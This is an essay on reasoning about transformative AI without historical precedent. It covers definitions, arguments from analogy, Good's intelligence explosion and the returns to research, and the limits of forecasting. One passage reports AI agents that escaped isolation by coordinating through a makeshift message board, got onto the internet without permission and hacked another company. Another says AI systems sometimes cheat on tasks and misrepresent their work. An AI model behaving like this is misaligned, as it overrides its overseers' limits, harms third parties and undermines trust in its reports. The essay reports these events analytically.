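# Reasoning about transformative AI without a historical precedent

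## What does it mean to call a technology unprecedented?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes human life at least as much as farming or industry did. AI has not yet caused such a change, so people trying to predict its effects mostly reason from older technologies, usually electricity, the printing press, nuclear weapons or the machines of the Industrial Revolution. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that the first machine to far surpass every human at all intellectual work would be the last invention humans need to make. His argument implies that all of these older technologies must fall short as precedents.

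Others expect AI to follow a familiar pattern. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls AI "normal", but it also counts electricity and the internet as normal, so the word does not imply small effects. An O'Reilly article summarizes the essay's view as being that AI is transformational yet "far from unprecedented". *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) describes AI as a continuation of earlier technological revolutions and possibly also a break with them. It is hard to tell how far these writers disagree, because "unprecedented" can mean several things.

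### Transformative AI

The standard definition of transformative AI comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Karnofsky defined it as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". He wanted a term about consequences, so the definition applies whether or not the machine is conscious or thinks the way people do.

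Because this leaves a lot to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed test that a system can pass in any of three ways:

- It could do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that then drives the transition.
- It could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of hiring people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages.
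- It could be the core of a technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main driver.

"Transformative AI" is a looser term than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) or "superintelligence". AGI usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can, and superintelligence means an intellect far beyond ours in virtually every domain. A system that could only read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments would be neither, but it might still be transformative.

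In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser reports that most people who encounter his colleague Karnofsky's definition think it refers to a much smaller change than Karnofsky had in mind, like the "4th industrial revolution" of popular discussion. To correct this misunderstanding, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution was much larger than anything he could attribute to the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

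Karnofsky's definition compares AI's effects with those of the two revolutions, which he also used as evidence. With two such events in roughly the last 10,000 years, one of them in the last 300, he thought it a mistake to dismiss another as "unprecedented or impossible". That is a fair reply to the claim that changes of this size do not happen, but it does much less to show that AI would cause one, or that the change would unfold as the earlier ones did. Karnofsky attributes both revolutions largely to technologies and ideas that people developed using their own intelligence, whereas in the first of his three cases AI would supply that intelligence.

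As of late 2026, AI systems can carry out long technical projects with little help, though this is not yet a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution. An engineer at the AI company Anthropic asked its model Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system. Starting from an empty folder, the model coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days and produced a prototype that boots on a laptop, according to the Hindustan Times, in *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. It also solved two open problems in theoretical physics and can control robots on tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Ethan Mollick, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls the model "almost" AGI, defining AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual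 tasks that can be done with a computer. His definition leaves out physical work and most actual jobs, and even among the tasks it covers, he finds many with parts where the model is much worse than people. A rival model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

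### Weaker and stronger uses of "transformative"

Many writers use "transformative" for much smaller changes than Karnofsky does. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) tries to classify these uses. According to the paper, they all involve practically irreversible change, meaning change that no motivated group could undo with the will, knowledge and resources available to it. Abolishing electricity now, for example, would very likely kill many people by disrupting things like healthcare and trade. The changes differ in breadth (how many aspects of life they affect) and extremity (how large they are for their time).

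This gives three levels. *Narrowly transformative* AI would irreversibly change mainly one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. *Transformative* AI would affect most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. *Radically transformative* AI would also be extreme enough to shift the trends in measures of human progress and well-being, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Karnofsky's "transformative AI" corresponds to the radical level, so two people can agree that AI will be "transformative" while one means a change like electricity and the other a change like the agricultural revolution.

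The examples at the middle level are what economists call general-purpose technologies. These start with a lot of room for improvement, spread across most of the economy and prompt further inventions, as electricity led to light bulbs and telephones. Nuclear weapons do not qualify, despite their effect on world politics. They also did not lead, at least directly, to anything broader, whereas steam power helped start the industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone therefore leave open whether AI would pass through the lower levels first and so give some warning of the radical one.

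### Four senses of "unprecedented"

A transformative technology can have precedents. When someone says that AI has none, they could be making any of four claims. The change might be larger in scale than any before it, or it might come faster. The technology might differ in kind, doing something no earlier technology did. Or it might produce its effects through a different causal mechanism than earlier technologies did. Any one of these claims could easily be true without the others.

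By Muehlhauser's measures, nothing else in recorded history matches the industrial revolution in scale. It is less clear that it was a new kind of change, because new techniques had transformed the way people live once before, when hunter-gatherers settled down to farm.

Whether generative AI, which produces text and images, has spread faster than any earlier technology depends on how speed is measured. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a study in which 40% of US adults had used it within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers had reached only 20% after three. But most of those people used it rarely, and in August 2024 it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. These figures are more than two years old, but the ambiguity remains. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that, by hours of use, generative AI may have spread more slowly than the PC did, especially after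 accounting for the PC's much higher price. They distinguish adoption, which is one person's or firm's decision to use a technology, from diffusion, the wider process by which it spreads into use. Diffusion can require changes to firms, social norms and laws, so it can be slow even when adoption is quick.

Nuclear weapons were different in kind. They changed how great powers decide whether to go to war with each other, and nobody has found a way to reverse this. They affected the economy much less, and for most people, as Makrehchi observes, ordinary life continued under deterrence and treaties.

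A technology can use a new mechanism to do an old job. Steam-powered mills burned coal, while earlier mills used flowing water, but both made thread and cloth.

The last sense matters most for prediction. A forecaster can start from a familiar pattern and adjust it if AI is only a bigger or faster instance of something familiar, but may have no reason to start there if the mechanism differs. Good's claim is that the mechanism differs, since people did the inventing in every earlier case. That doesn't settle whether familiar patterns still apply, because a technology has more than one mechanism. Narayanan and Kapoor base their case for slow economic change on the time organisations take to develop applications and adapt to them, and they say the argument holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". Someone could accept that AI will transform invention and still agree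 with them about the economy.

### How an argument from analogy works

"Electricity took decades to pay off, so AI will too" is an argument from analogy. In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements are alike. By this definition, the argument doesn't fail just because a dynamo looks nothing like a chatbot.

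An argument by analogy has a simple form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* sets out. One reasons from a familiar source case to an unfamiliar target case. The two share some known features, and the source case has a further feature, so the target case probably has that feature too, or something like it. The conclusion never follows with certainty.

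In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed writing such arguments in two columns. Her simplest example, as Bartha (2015) recounts in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, asks whether there might be humans on the moon. Earth and moon are both spherical; Earth has an atmosphere and the moon has none; Earth has humans, and the moon gets a question mark. The argument about electricity fits the same layout:

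| | Source case: electricity | Target case: AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shared feature | Useful in most industries | Useful in most industries |
| Shared feature | Improved over decades | Still improving |
| Supposed cause | Owners had to redesign their factories to gain from it | Firms may have to reorganise work to gain from it |
| Outcome | Productivity gains took decades | ? |

Hesse called the relations across the columns horizontal and those down a column vertical. Horizontal relations are the similarities and differences that people usually argue about. Vertical relations connect the features within one case, and her causal condition requires them to be causal. The shared features must help to produce the outcome in the source case, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of cause could operate in the target. The argument in the table depends on the third row. It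 would fail if a critic showed that firms can get the full benefit of AI without reorganising, but a list of twenty other differences between dynamos and language models would not weaken it.

Besides a causal link between the properties, Hesse required that the cases share observable similarities and not differ in any essential respect. Philosophers have found all three requirements too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory and inferred a thirteenth, that pointed metal would attract it. His argument was good even though he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the thirteenth. Franklin could also test his conclusion, and he proposed doing so. Nobody can run an equivalent test on transformative AI beforehand, which seems a good reason to hold comparisons with it to something close to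 Hesse's standard.

Bartha's own version is looser. He requires a clear connection, causal or otherwise, between the shared features and the predicted one in the source case. He also requires that there be no "critical disanalogy", a difference that would break that connection in the target case.

We can't judge an analogy by counting similarities. For example, one might argue that because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, simple life may exist on Mars. Mars resembles Antarctica more closely today than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was probably warmer. But the warmer Mars was more likely to support life, because cold hinders life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has produced an acceptable general rule for drawing inferences from analogies, so we have to judge each comparison on its own details.

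### No analogy, or no single good one

"There is no analogy for AI" is more defensible if it means that no single past case fits closely enough to predict from. That reading leaves room for learning different things from different cases, as Makrehchi does when he compares AI to nuclear technology for its irreversible risks, to the Industrial Revolution for its effects on work, and to fifty years of computing for the way a few companies dominate production while use spreads widely. The stronger reading, that nothing in the past resembles AI in any useful respect, is hard to believe of a technology that runs on computers, spreads through firms and has military uses.

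Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone face the same difficulty with their radical level of change. They find no clear evidence that any one technology has ever caused change of that size by itself, although they allow that the domestication of plants and the steam engine started the agricultural and industrial revolutions. They attribute those revolutions to clusters of technologies, perhaps together with other social factors. They add that AI may be more like a cluster too, since it includes language processing, computer vision and robotics.

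How closely a historical analogy must fit depends on its purpose. Some analogies are meant only to show that an idea deserves to be taken seriously, and others to show that it is probable. Karnofsky uses the two revolutions for the first purpose, so a loose resemblance is enough. Makrehchi's argument needs a closer fit. He argues that no past upheaval was a true singularity, a break after which the old rules stop applying, because societies eventually brought each one under new norms and institutions. He concludes from this that AI will probably be governable in its typical effects, though perhaps not in its most extreme ones. That inference depends on a vertical relation, namely that institutions had time to catch up. By his own account, institutions had decades to adapt to printing, but the governance of AI would have to move at "software speed".

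### The forecaster's vocabulary

Forecasters often work from a group of past cases instead of one. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman illustrates this with a school textbook he and some colleagues were writing in the 1970s. The team expected to finish in about two years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared, and learned that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years.

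The team's own estimate was an inside view, a forecast based on the causes at work in the particular case, such as the plan and the pace so far. The expert's answer gave them an outside view, a forecast based on the outcomes of similar past cases. Those earlier teams were the reference class, the set of cases to which the new one is supposed to belong. The 40% was a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred within the class. (People now use "outside view" more loosely, as noted on LessWrong, a forum where the term is popular.) The book took eight years. Kahneman calls the outside view's accuracy in this case a fluke but defends the method on general grounds.

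All this should make anyone wary of calling a case unprecedented. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) reports that decision makers strongly tend to treat their problems as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. The textbook team did this even though an expert in the room knew the statistics.

But Kahneman defends the outside view on the condition that the reference class is properly chosen. The choice is fairly obvious for a textbook, but AI could be classed with general-purpose technologies, with weapons that changed the nature of war, or with revolutions in how people produce what they live on. The choice matters because, as the philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the probability of an event can change with how one classifies it. And if Karnofsky's two revolutions are the right class for AI, there are only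 two cases to estimate from.

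## Would a machine that can invent be the last invention?

I. J. Good's last-invention claim is the best-known reason to think that AI belongs in none of the usual reference classes. Good (1965) made the argument in three sentences of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* and devoted much of the paper to a theory of how the brain works. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".

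### Good's argument

Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He then argues as follows:

1. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
2. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
3. This would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, which design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
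4. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Step 2 has a small gap. A machine that is better than any person at designing machines can design better ones than people can, but it may not be able to design one better than itself. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, fills the gap by supposing that people designed the first such machine. That machine is then no better than the best one people can design, so it can design one better than itself. This reasoning is less secure for AI that other AI has helped to build, because a machine that surpasses every person might not surpass the combination of people and AI that designed it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic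 rose from the low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

People who quote Good often leave out the proviso in step 4. Chalmers and Gizmodo both end their quotations just before it. Without the proviso, the argument gives no reason to think the machine would do its inventing for us. Good also expected the machine to explain how to control it, which is still a long way off. Chan and colleagues call the reliable use of AI to oversee AI an unsolved problem. They describe an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Roughly 1,200 of its AI agents were supposed to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face.

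Good was too optimistic about dates. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he had guessed 1978. He reasoned that the hard part was matching the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would then cost many times more, but going from an ordinary baby to the baby Newton would add only a small percentage to the cost. The missed dates don't refute his argument, which concerns only what would happen once such a machine existed.

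### Three meanings of "last"

Good claimed that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that humans *need* make, meaning that people could then stop inventing. He based this on the intelligence explosion, but the claim doesn't require one. An ultraintelligent machine that never improved could still take over all inventing if there were enough copies of it. If copies were scarce, people would still have a reason to invent whatever the machines weren't available to work on, even though the machines would do it better.

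The last invention that humans need to make may not be the last one they *do* make, because people may go on inventing things when they no longer need to. They still play chess, although computers beat them at it. They might also distrust the machines, or pass laws that reserve some research for humans. In his 1962 essay, Good expected only that human scientists "might have to take a back seat". An editor's note printed with the essay adds that human scientists might even keep an advantage in some very difficult fields, because they can get clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language. Good did expect humans to stop inventing machines, because he thought ultraintelligent machines would design all later ones.

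Good's argument implies that the machine would not be the last invention ever made, because an intelligence explosion is a long series of inventions. He declined to guess what principles the later ones would use.

The argument supports the claim that people would no longer need to invent, if the machines are plentiful and under control. Whether invention would also become extremely fast depends on whether there is an intelligence explosion. Even then, Narayanan and Kapoor argue, people may not start using the inventions quickly.

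### From better design to an explosion

Chalmers's reconstruction makes step 3's assumptions easier to see. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that it will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. He allows centuries for AI and decades for each later stage. All three claims hold only if nothing prevents intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. He calls such obstacles "defeaters", and possible ones include disasters, deliberate prevention and a lack of interest.

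To get from AI to AI+, we need a method of producing intelligence that is itself easy to improve. Human reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but, as Chalmers points out, having better sex would not make our children more intelligent. He thinks machine learning probably does qualify, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's intelligence explosion. Here Chalmers relies on his proportionality thesis, that a machine's ability to design other intelligent machines always grows in proportion to its own intelligence. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the one before, then after 100 generations the machines are almost 14,000 times as intelligent as at the start. But if a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on, as in an example Chalmers gives, the machines keep improving forever but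 the total gain never exceeds about 21%. In both cases machines design better machines, so step 2 of Good's argument can be true even if step 3 is false.

Chalmers finds the thesis plausible, at least over a limited range. He suggests that 10% more intelligence would bring breakthroughs that raise the next generation's intelligence by much more than 10%. His evidence is that a relatively small advantage in design ability let Alan Turing design a computer, while an average person would design nothing important. He adds that the argument doesn't need a single quantity called "intelligence". Programming ability would be enough if good programmers can create better ones and programming ability goes together with other abilities we care about.

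Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is motivation, since people may decide not to build such machines, or the machines may not want successors. Good had already noted in his 1962 essay that a selfish machine might not want to design its replacement, and he suggested letting it improve itself instead.

### How returns to research decide the outcome

Economists make the proportionality thesis more precise by defining the returns to research, *r*, as the number of times a technology's capability doubles each time the total research done on it doubles. For AI, "capability" can mean the amount of research that AI can do on a fixed stock of computers.

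*r* combines two kinds of diminishing returns, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls "fishing out" and "stepping on toes". Fishing out means each advance takes more work than the last, because researchers find the easy ideas first. Stepping on toes means adding more researchers in parallel helps less and less, for example because they duplicate each other's work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the formula *r* = λ/β, where λ is lower when researchers get in each other's way more, and β is higher the faster ideas get harder to find.

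Suppose AI does all AI research, so research goes twice as fast whenever AI's capability doubles. To keep the arithmetic simple, this ignores the effort wasted when parallel research projects duplicate each other.

If *r* is 2, total research has to grow only about 1.4-fold to double capability. The next doubling takes 1.4 times as much work as the last one, but the workforce is twice as large, so it takes only 0.7 times as long. If *r* is 0.5, total research has to grow fourfold for each doubling. The next doubling takes four times as much work with only twice the workforce, so it takes twice as long. If *r* is exactly 1, the extra work and the extra workforce cancel out, and each doubling takes the same amount of time. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

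This is how the first five doublings would go if the first took a year:

| *r* | Length of each doubling, in months | Time until capability is 32 times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 | 31 years |
| 0.8 | 12, 14.3, 17, 20.2, 24 | 7.3 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5, 7.6 | 4 years |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 2.8 years |

With *r* at 0.5, the tenth doubling would take 512 years. With *r* at 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into the first 41 months. That is physically impossible, so eventually *r* would have to fall or something else would have to limit progress. The important question is how far capability would advance before then.

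The table also shows that whether *r* is above or below 1 makes little difference at first. Over the first five doublings, an *r* of 1.2 saves a bit more than three years compared with an *r* of 0.8. The gap becomes enormous only if *r* stays the same for many more doublings.

### Falling research productivity

In most fields, ideas do get harder to find. The standard evidence is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. As Thorstad (2024) recounts in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, they found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. The number of transistors on a chip still doubled about every two years, but only because the industry put in far more labour and money. Thorstad gives similar examples from other fields, including drug development. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation)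 led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it led to less than one.

Thorstad thinks AI researchers could not escape fishing out, because it is a feature of the problem regardless of who is working on it.

But *r* can be above 1 even when research productivity is falling. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research increased eighteenfold, or about four doublings, so *r* for chips was roughly 5. If each doubling of transistors had also doubled the number of chip researchers, progress would have accelerated despite the fall in productivity. That didn't happen because the researchers were people, and their numbers didn't depend on the number of transistors.

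Thorstad would object that the number of transistors on a chip is not a measure of intelligence. That number grew about 33 million times on the best chips between 1972 and 2022, but it would be odd to say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research by Thompson and colleagues in which exponential growth in computing power led to only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil.

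This objection is weaker than it looks because it depends on the scale used to measure ability. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a player who gains 400 points multiplies their odds against the same opponent by ten, and a steady rise in rating is exponential growth in those odds. Chalmers had already noted that the argument for an explosion can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail when that measure is rescaled. The relevant measure for *r* is how much research the machines can do.

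Thorstad has other objections that don't depend on the scale:

- An explosion is an extraordinary claim, so it needs extraordinary evidence. Chalmers's example of Turing is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when there were still plenty of easy discoveries to make.
- One bottleneck is enough to slow everything down. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes only ten times faster.
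- Growth runs into physical limits, such as energy, money and the size of atoms.
- Rapid growth often levels off. A well-known model from 1960 implied that the human population would become infinite by 2026.

These are good reasons not to extend a curve indefinitely. But Thorstad is arguing against the hypothesis that AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, and he grants for the sake of argument that it may approach human intelligence. His objections are much weaker against the claim that people might no longer need to invent.

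### Estimates for AI research

One way to answer the point about diminishing returns is to measure them. Eth and Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), argue from such measurements that the feedback from AI doing AI research could outweigh diminishing returns. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), put *r*, the returns to research effort, between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research.

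Chan and colleagues, who include academics as well as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, calculate how much AI progress would speed up once AI does all AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

These estimates are shaky. Ho and Whitfill mainly argue that the existing data are too weak to settle the matter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports an estimate of *r* for computer chess of only 0.83.

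Tadepalli also thinks a single *r* leaves out something important. It implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, research consists of many tasks that cannot easily replace one another. AI can improve in *capability*, which he defines as the share of these tasks it can do at all, or in *efficiency*, which is how much it gets done on them with a given amount of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks, and the AI workforce doesn't grow. An explosion requires returns above 1 on both.

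His central estimate of *r* is 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency, where the 95% range is 0.45 to 2.52. In the simple model above, an *r* of 1.07 would make each doubling only about 4% shorter than the last. When he ran his model 200,000 times with different plausible inputs, an explosion happened in 49% of the runs. He warns against reading this as a probability, because the data are noisy and come from past AI development.

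The model gives a partial answer to Thorstad's point about bottlenecks. In it, people always keep some of the tasks, but an explosion can still happen if their share shrinks fast enough. However, the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, and Chan and colleagues report that the limited data on this question point the other way. If experiments need proportionally more computing power as AI systems grow, better software alone could not produce an explosion. Training a leading model can also take three months or more, however clever the researchers are.

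Even if AI research did speed up, other kinds of invention would still face diminishing returns. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would take at least a 600-fold increase in total research effort over that decade. In the paper's conservative scenario, however, AI increases research effort ten-million-fold.

AI researchers have tended to doubt that explosive growth would soon follow once machines outperform people at every task. In surveys that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites, their median probability of this happening within two years was 20%. The latest of these surveys appeared in 2024, before AI was doing much research.

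### AI doing research in 2026

In 1962, Good conceded that machines might reach a limit and produce work that looked "uninspired by gifted human standards". Some of the AI research that machines do is now better than that. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems working on their own have found better solutions to an AI safety research problem than human experts did. In an early proof of concept, an automated pipeline generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference.

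In 2023, the best AI systems could only do AI research tasks that take a person seconds, and they can now do some that take experts hours or days. The evaluation group METR times skilled people on software and research tasks, then estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. In the METR figures that Tadepalli uses, this length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

Research also involves deciding which experiments to run. In some situations, according to Chan and colleagues, AI systems already predict better than human experts which research ideas will work and which next steps are worth taking. If computing power for experiments is a bottleneck, choosing them well is one way to ease it.

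Other sciences may be harder to speed up than AI research. In AI research, an AI agent can change a program, run it and quickly see whether it got better. In fields like biology, progress may depend more on slow and expensive experiments. If AI speeds up generating hypotheses more than testing them, untested hypotheses will pile up, and an explosion in AI research would not necessarily cause one in science as a whole.

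AI systems still need human help, even in AI research. Chan and colleagues cite OpenAI's GPT-6, which fails some of the company's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. AI systems also sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, which would be a serious weakness in machines that had to design and judge their own successors. A high benchmark score does not always mean that a system makes people more productive.

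By the companies' own figures, AI is doing more of the work with less help. Anthropic reports that AI completed 26% of its research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. That is still far from the full automation assumed in the simple model. Chan and colleagues conclude that the productivity gains are not yet large enough to trigger an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

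## Why is it hard to think about what would follow?

People give several reasons why it is hard to say what the world would be like if AI did all the inventing. Some apply to any forecast about the distant future, and others apply only if a machine can invent.

In *AI is to future as new world was to 16th century Europe*, a New York Times column, Douthat (2026) compares people judging AI today to a European in 1500 judging reports of the Americas. The European has never been there and relies on explorers, who have a strong incentive to exaggerate because they need money for the next voyage. Columbus may have found islands like the Canaries, only bigger and more profitable. He may have found whole continents, which would create some empires and destroy others. Or he may have found a place where ordinary history ends, with a Fountain of Youth. Douthat matches these readings, respectively, to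 the views that AI is like the internet, that it is like the Industrial Revolution, and that people will merge with their machines or be destroyed by them. The second reading was right about the Americas, but nobody could have been certain of that in 1500.

### Every invention so far has led to more human inventions

People kept inventing after the plough, the printing press, the steam engine and the computer. One might conclude that they will keep inventing after AI too, and that Good was wrong to call any machine the last invention people need to make.

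The record of past inventions is long, but none of them could invent, so people still had to. The history of arithmetic shows why such a record can be a poor guide. The abacus, tables of logarithms and the slide rule all made calculation faster, but a person still had to work through each calculation. By 1900 that had been true for many centuries, yet it was no evidence about whether an electronic computer would need a person to do the same. The job of "computer", which people once held in offices and observatories, no longer exists.

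The philosopher Karl Popper distinguished scientific laws, which hold universally, from trends, which can stop or reverse when the conditions behind them change (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Karl Popper*). "People keep inventing" describes a trend, and one of the conditions behind it is that nothing else can invent. In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Qureshi (2026) draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. Qureshi argues that society has only ever progressed as fast as people could produce ideas and put them into practice, so progress might become much faster if AI could do both.

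The history of invention is better evidence about AI that helps human inventors than about AI that replaces them. Much of AI's work in science has been of the first kind. According to *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a review of AI in scientific research, AI's greatest successes have generally been solutions to highly specific problems within frameworks that scientists had already established, though it adds that future systems may differ in kind. We can't learn from the history of invention whether anyone will build a machine that surpasses people at all intellectual work, or whether people would still need to invent if someone did.

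A European in 1500 could have made a similar mistake. Sailors heading into the Atlantic had found Madeira and the Azores, so it was natural to expect more islands. But they had found only islands partly because they had not yet sailed far enough to reach a continent.

### Predicting a mind cleverer than ours

The best-known argument that nobody can see past superhuman AI comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called the arrival of such AI "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He wrote that science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate carefully had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". The only analogy he could offer for what follows was the rise of humankind. In a 1995 interview with Wired, excerpted by Elon University, he described things beyond that point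 as "completely unknowable".

*Event Horizon Thesis*, a LessWrong wiki entry by steven0461, argues for this view on the grounds that if you could always predict what a superintelligence would do, you would be one yourself.

Even if we can't always predict what a transformative AI would do, we can still make useful predictions about it. Imagine a beginner watching Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, play an ordinary grandmaster. The beginner can't predict Kasparov's moves, because anyone who could would play as well as he does. But the beginner can predict that Kasparov will probably win, because they know what he is trying to do and how good he is at it.

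This reply to Vinge works, but it leaves a lot unpredictable:

- **How the machine reaches its goal.** In chess only the result counts. Elsewhere the method can matter more, for example if a machine finds a cure for a disease by running experiments that nobody would have approved.
- **What the goal is.** The rules of chess tell us what Kasparov wants. Nobody can yet be that sure about an AI system.
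- **Whether skill makes a difference.** At noughts and crosses, Kasparov could only draw against a careful child. A superintelligence might likewise have to wait for a slow experiment to finish.
- **Who wins between equals.** If several equally capable machines have conflicting goals, knowing that they are all brilliant doesn't tell us which of them will succeed.

Vinge later softened his claim. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited comments on it, as he recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. In his reply in *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) wrote only that superhuman intelligence would lead to progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past", and that he found some scenarios for the post-human world more likely than others. Hanson (1998), also in *Singularity*, was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable".

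The literal version would rule out many other predictions about superhuman AI. Yudkowsky (2007) points out that it contradicts forecasts for 2099 that assume computer chips will keep improving at their present rate after machines become smarter than people. It would also rule out Good's intelligence explosion, which is a prediction about what very intelligent machines would do.

Nobody in Seville in 1500 could have foreseen that Hernán Cortés would defeat the Aztecs in 1521 by allying with their local enemies. But people there could have safely guessed that men who had borrowed money to look for gold would keep looking for it. That guess was easy because the explorers had familiar human motives, which an AI system might not have.

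### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Popper thought that history was unpredictable even without superhuman machines. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his argument from the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. Its main steps are:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
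3. So we cannot predict the future course of history.

Popper's reason for step 2 is that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone in 1957 had known exactly how the internet would work, that knowledge would already have existed in 1957. Popper later published what he considered a full proof that no predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can scientifically predict its own future results. If he was right, a superintelligent machine could not foresee its own discoveries either.

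Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that step 2 is true only by definition. "Future knowledge" just means knowledge we don't have yet, and a definition can't show that there will be any. The objection is correct but doesn't help forecasters much, since the article still expects unknown discoveries to influence history. It also mentions a more useful objection, that people can sometimes foresee a discovery in outline. At the start of the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build it.

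Popper ruled out predicting historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge influences them. He accepted conditional predictions, which state what will happen if certain conditions hold. Claims about an intelligence explosion can take this form. For example, if AI does all AI research, the returns to research stay above 1 and nothing else gets in the way, progress will accelerate.

Popper's argument applies to every technology, but AI might make the problem worse by producing a lot of new knowledge in a short time. Qureshi cites researchers who argue that AI could compress a century of progress into a decade. If the discoveries made between 1925 and 2025 had come ten times as fast, they would all have arrived by 1935, with the first atomic bomb exploding in 1927 and the World Wide Web opening to the public in 1931. Anyone making a ten-year plan in 1925 would have needed to foresee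 as much as someone making a hundred-year plan at the actual pace, with a tenth of the time to correct mistakes.

However, a discovery can be made long before it changes how most people live. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations will be slow to adapt to AI, plans for schools or pensions might not go out of date nearly so fast.

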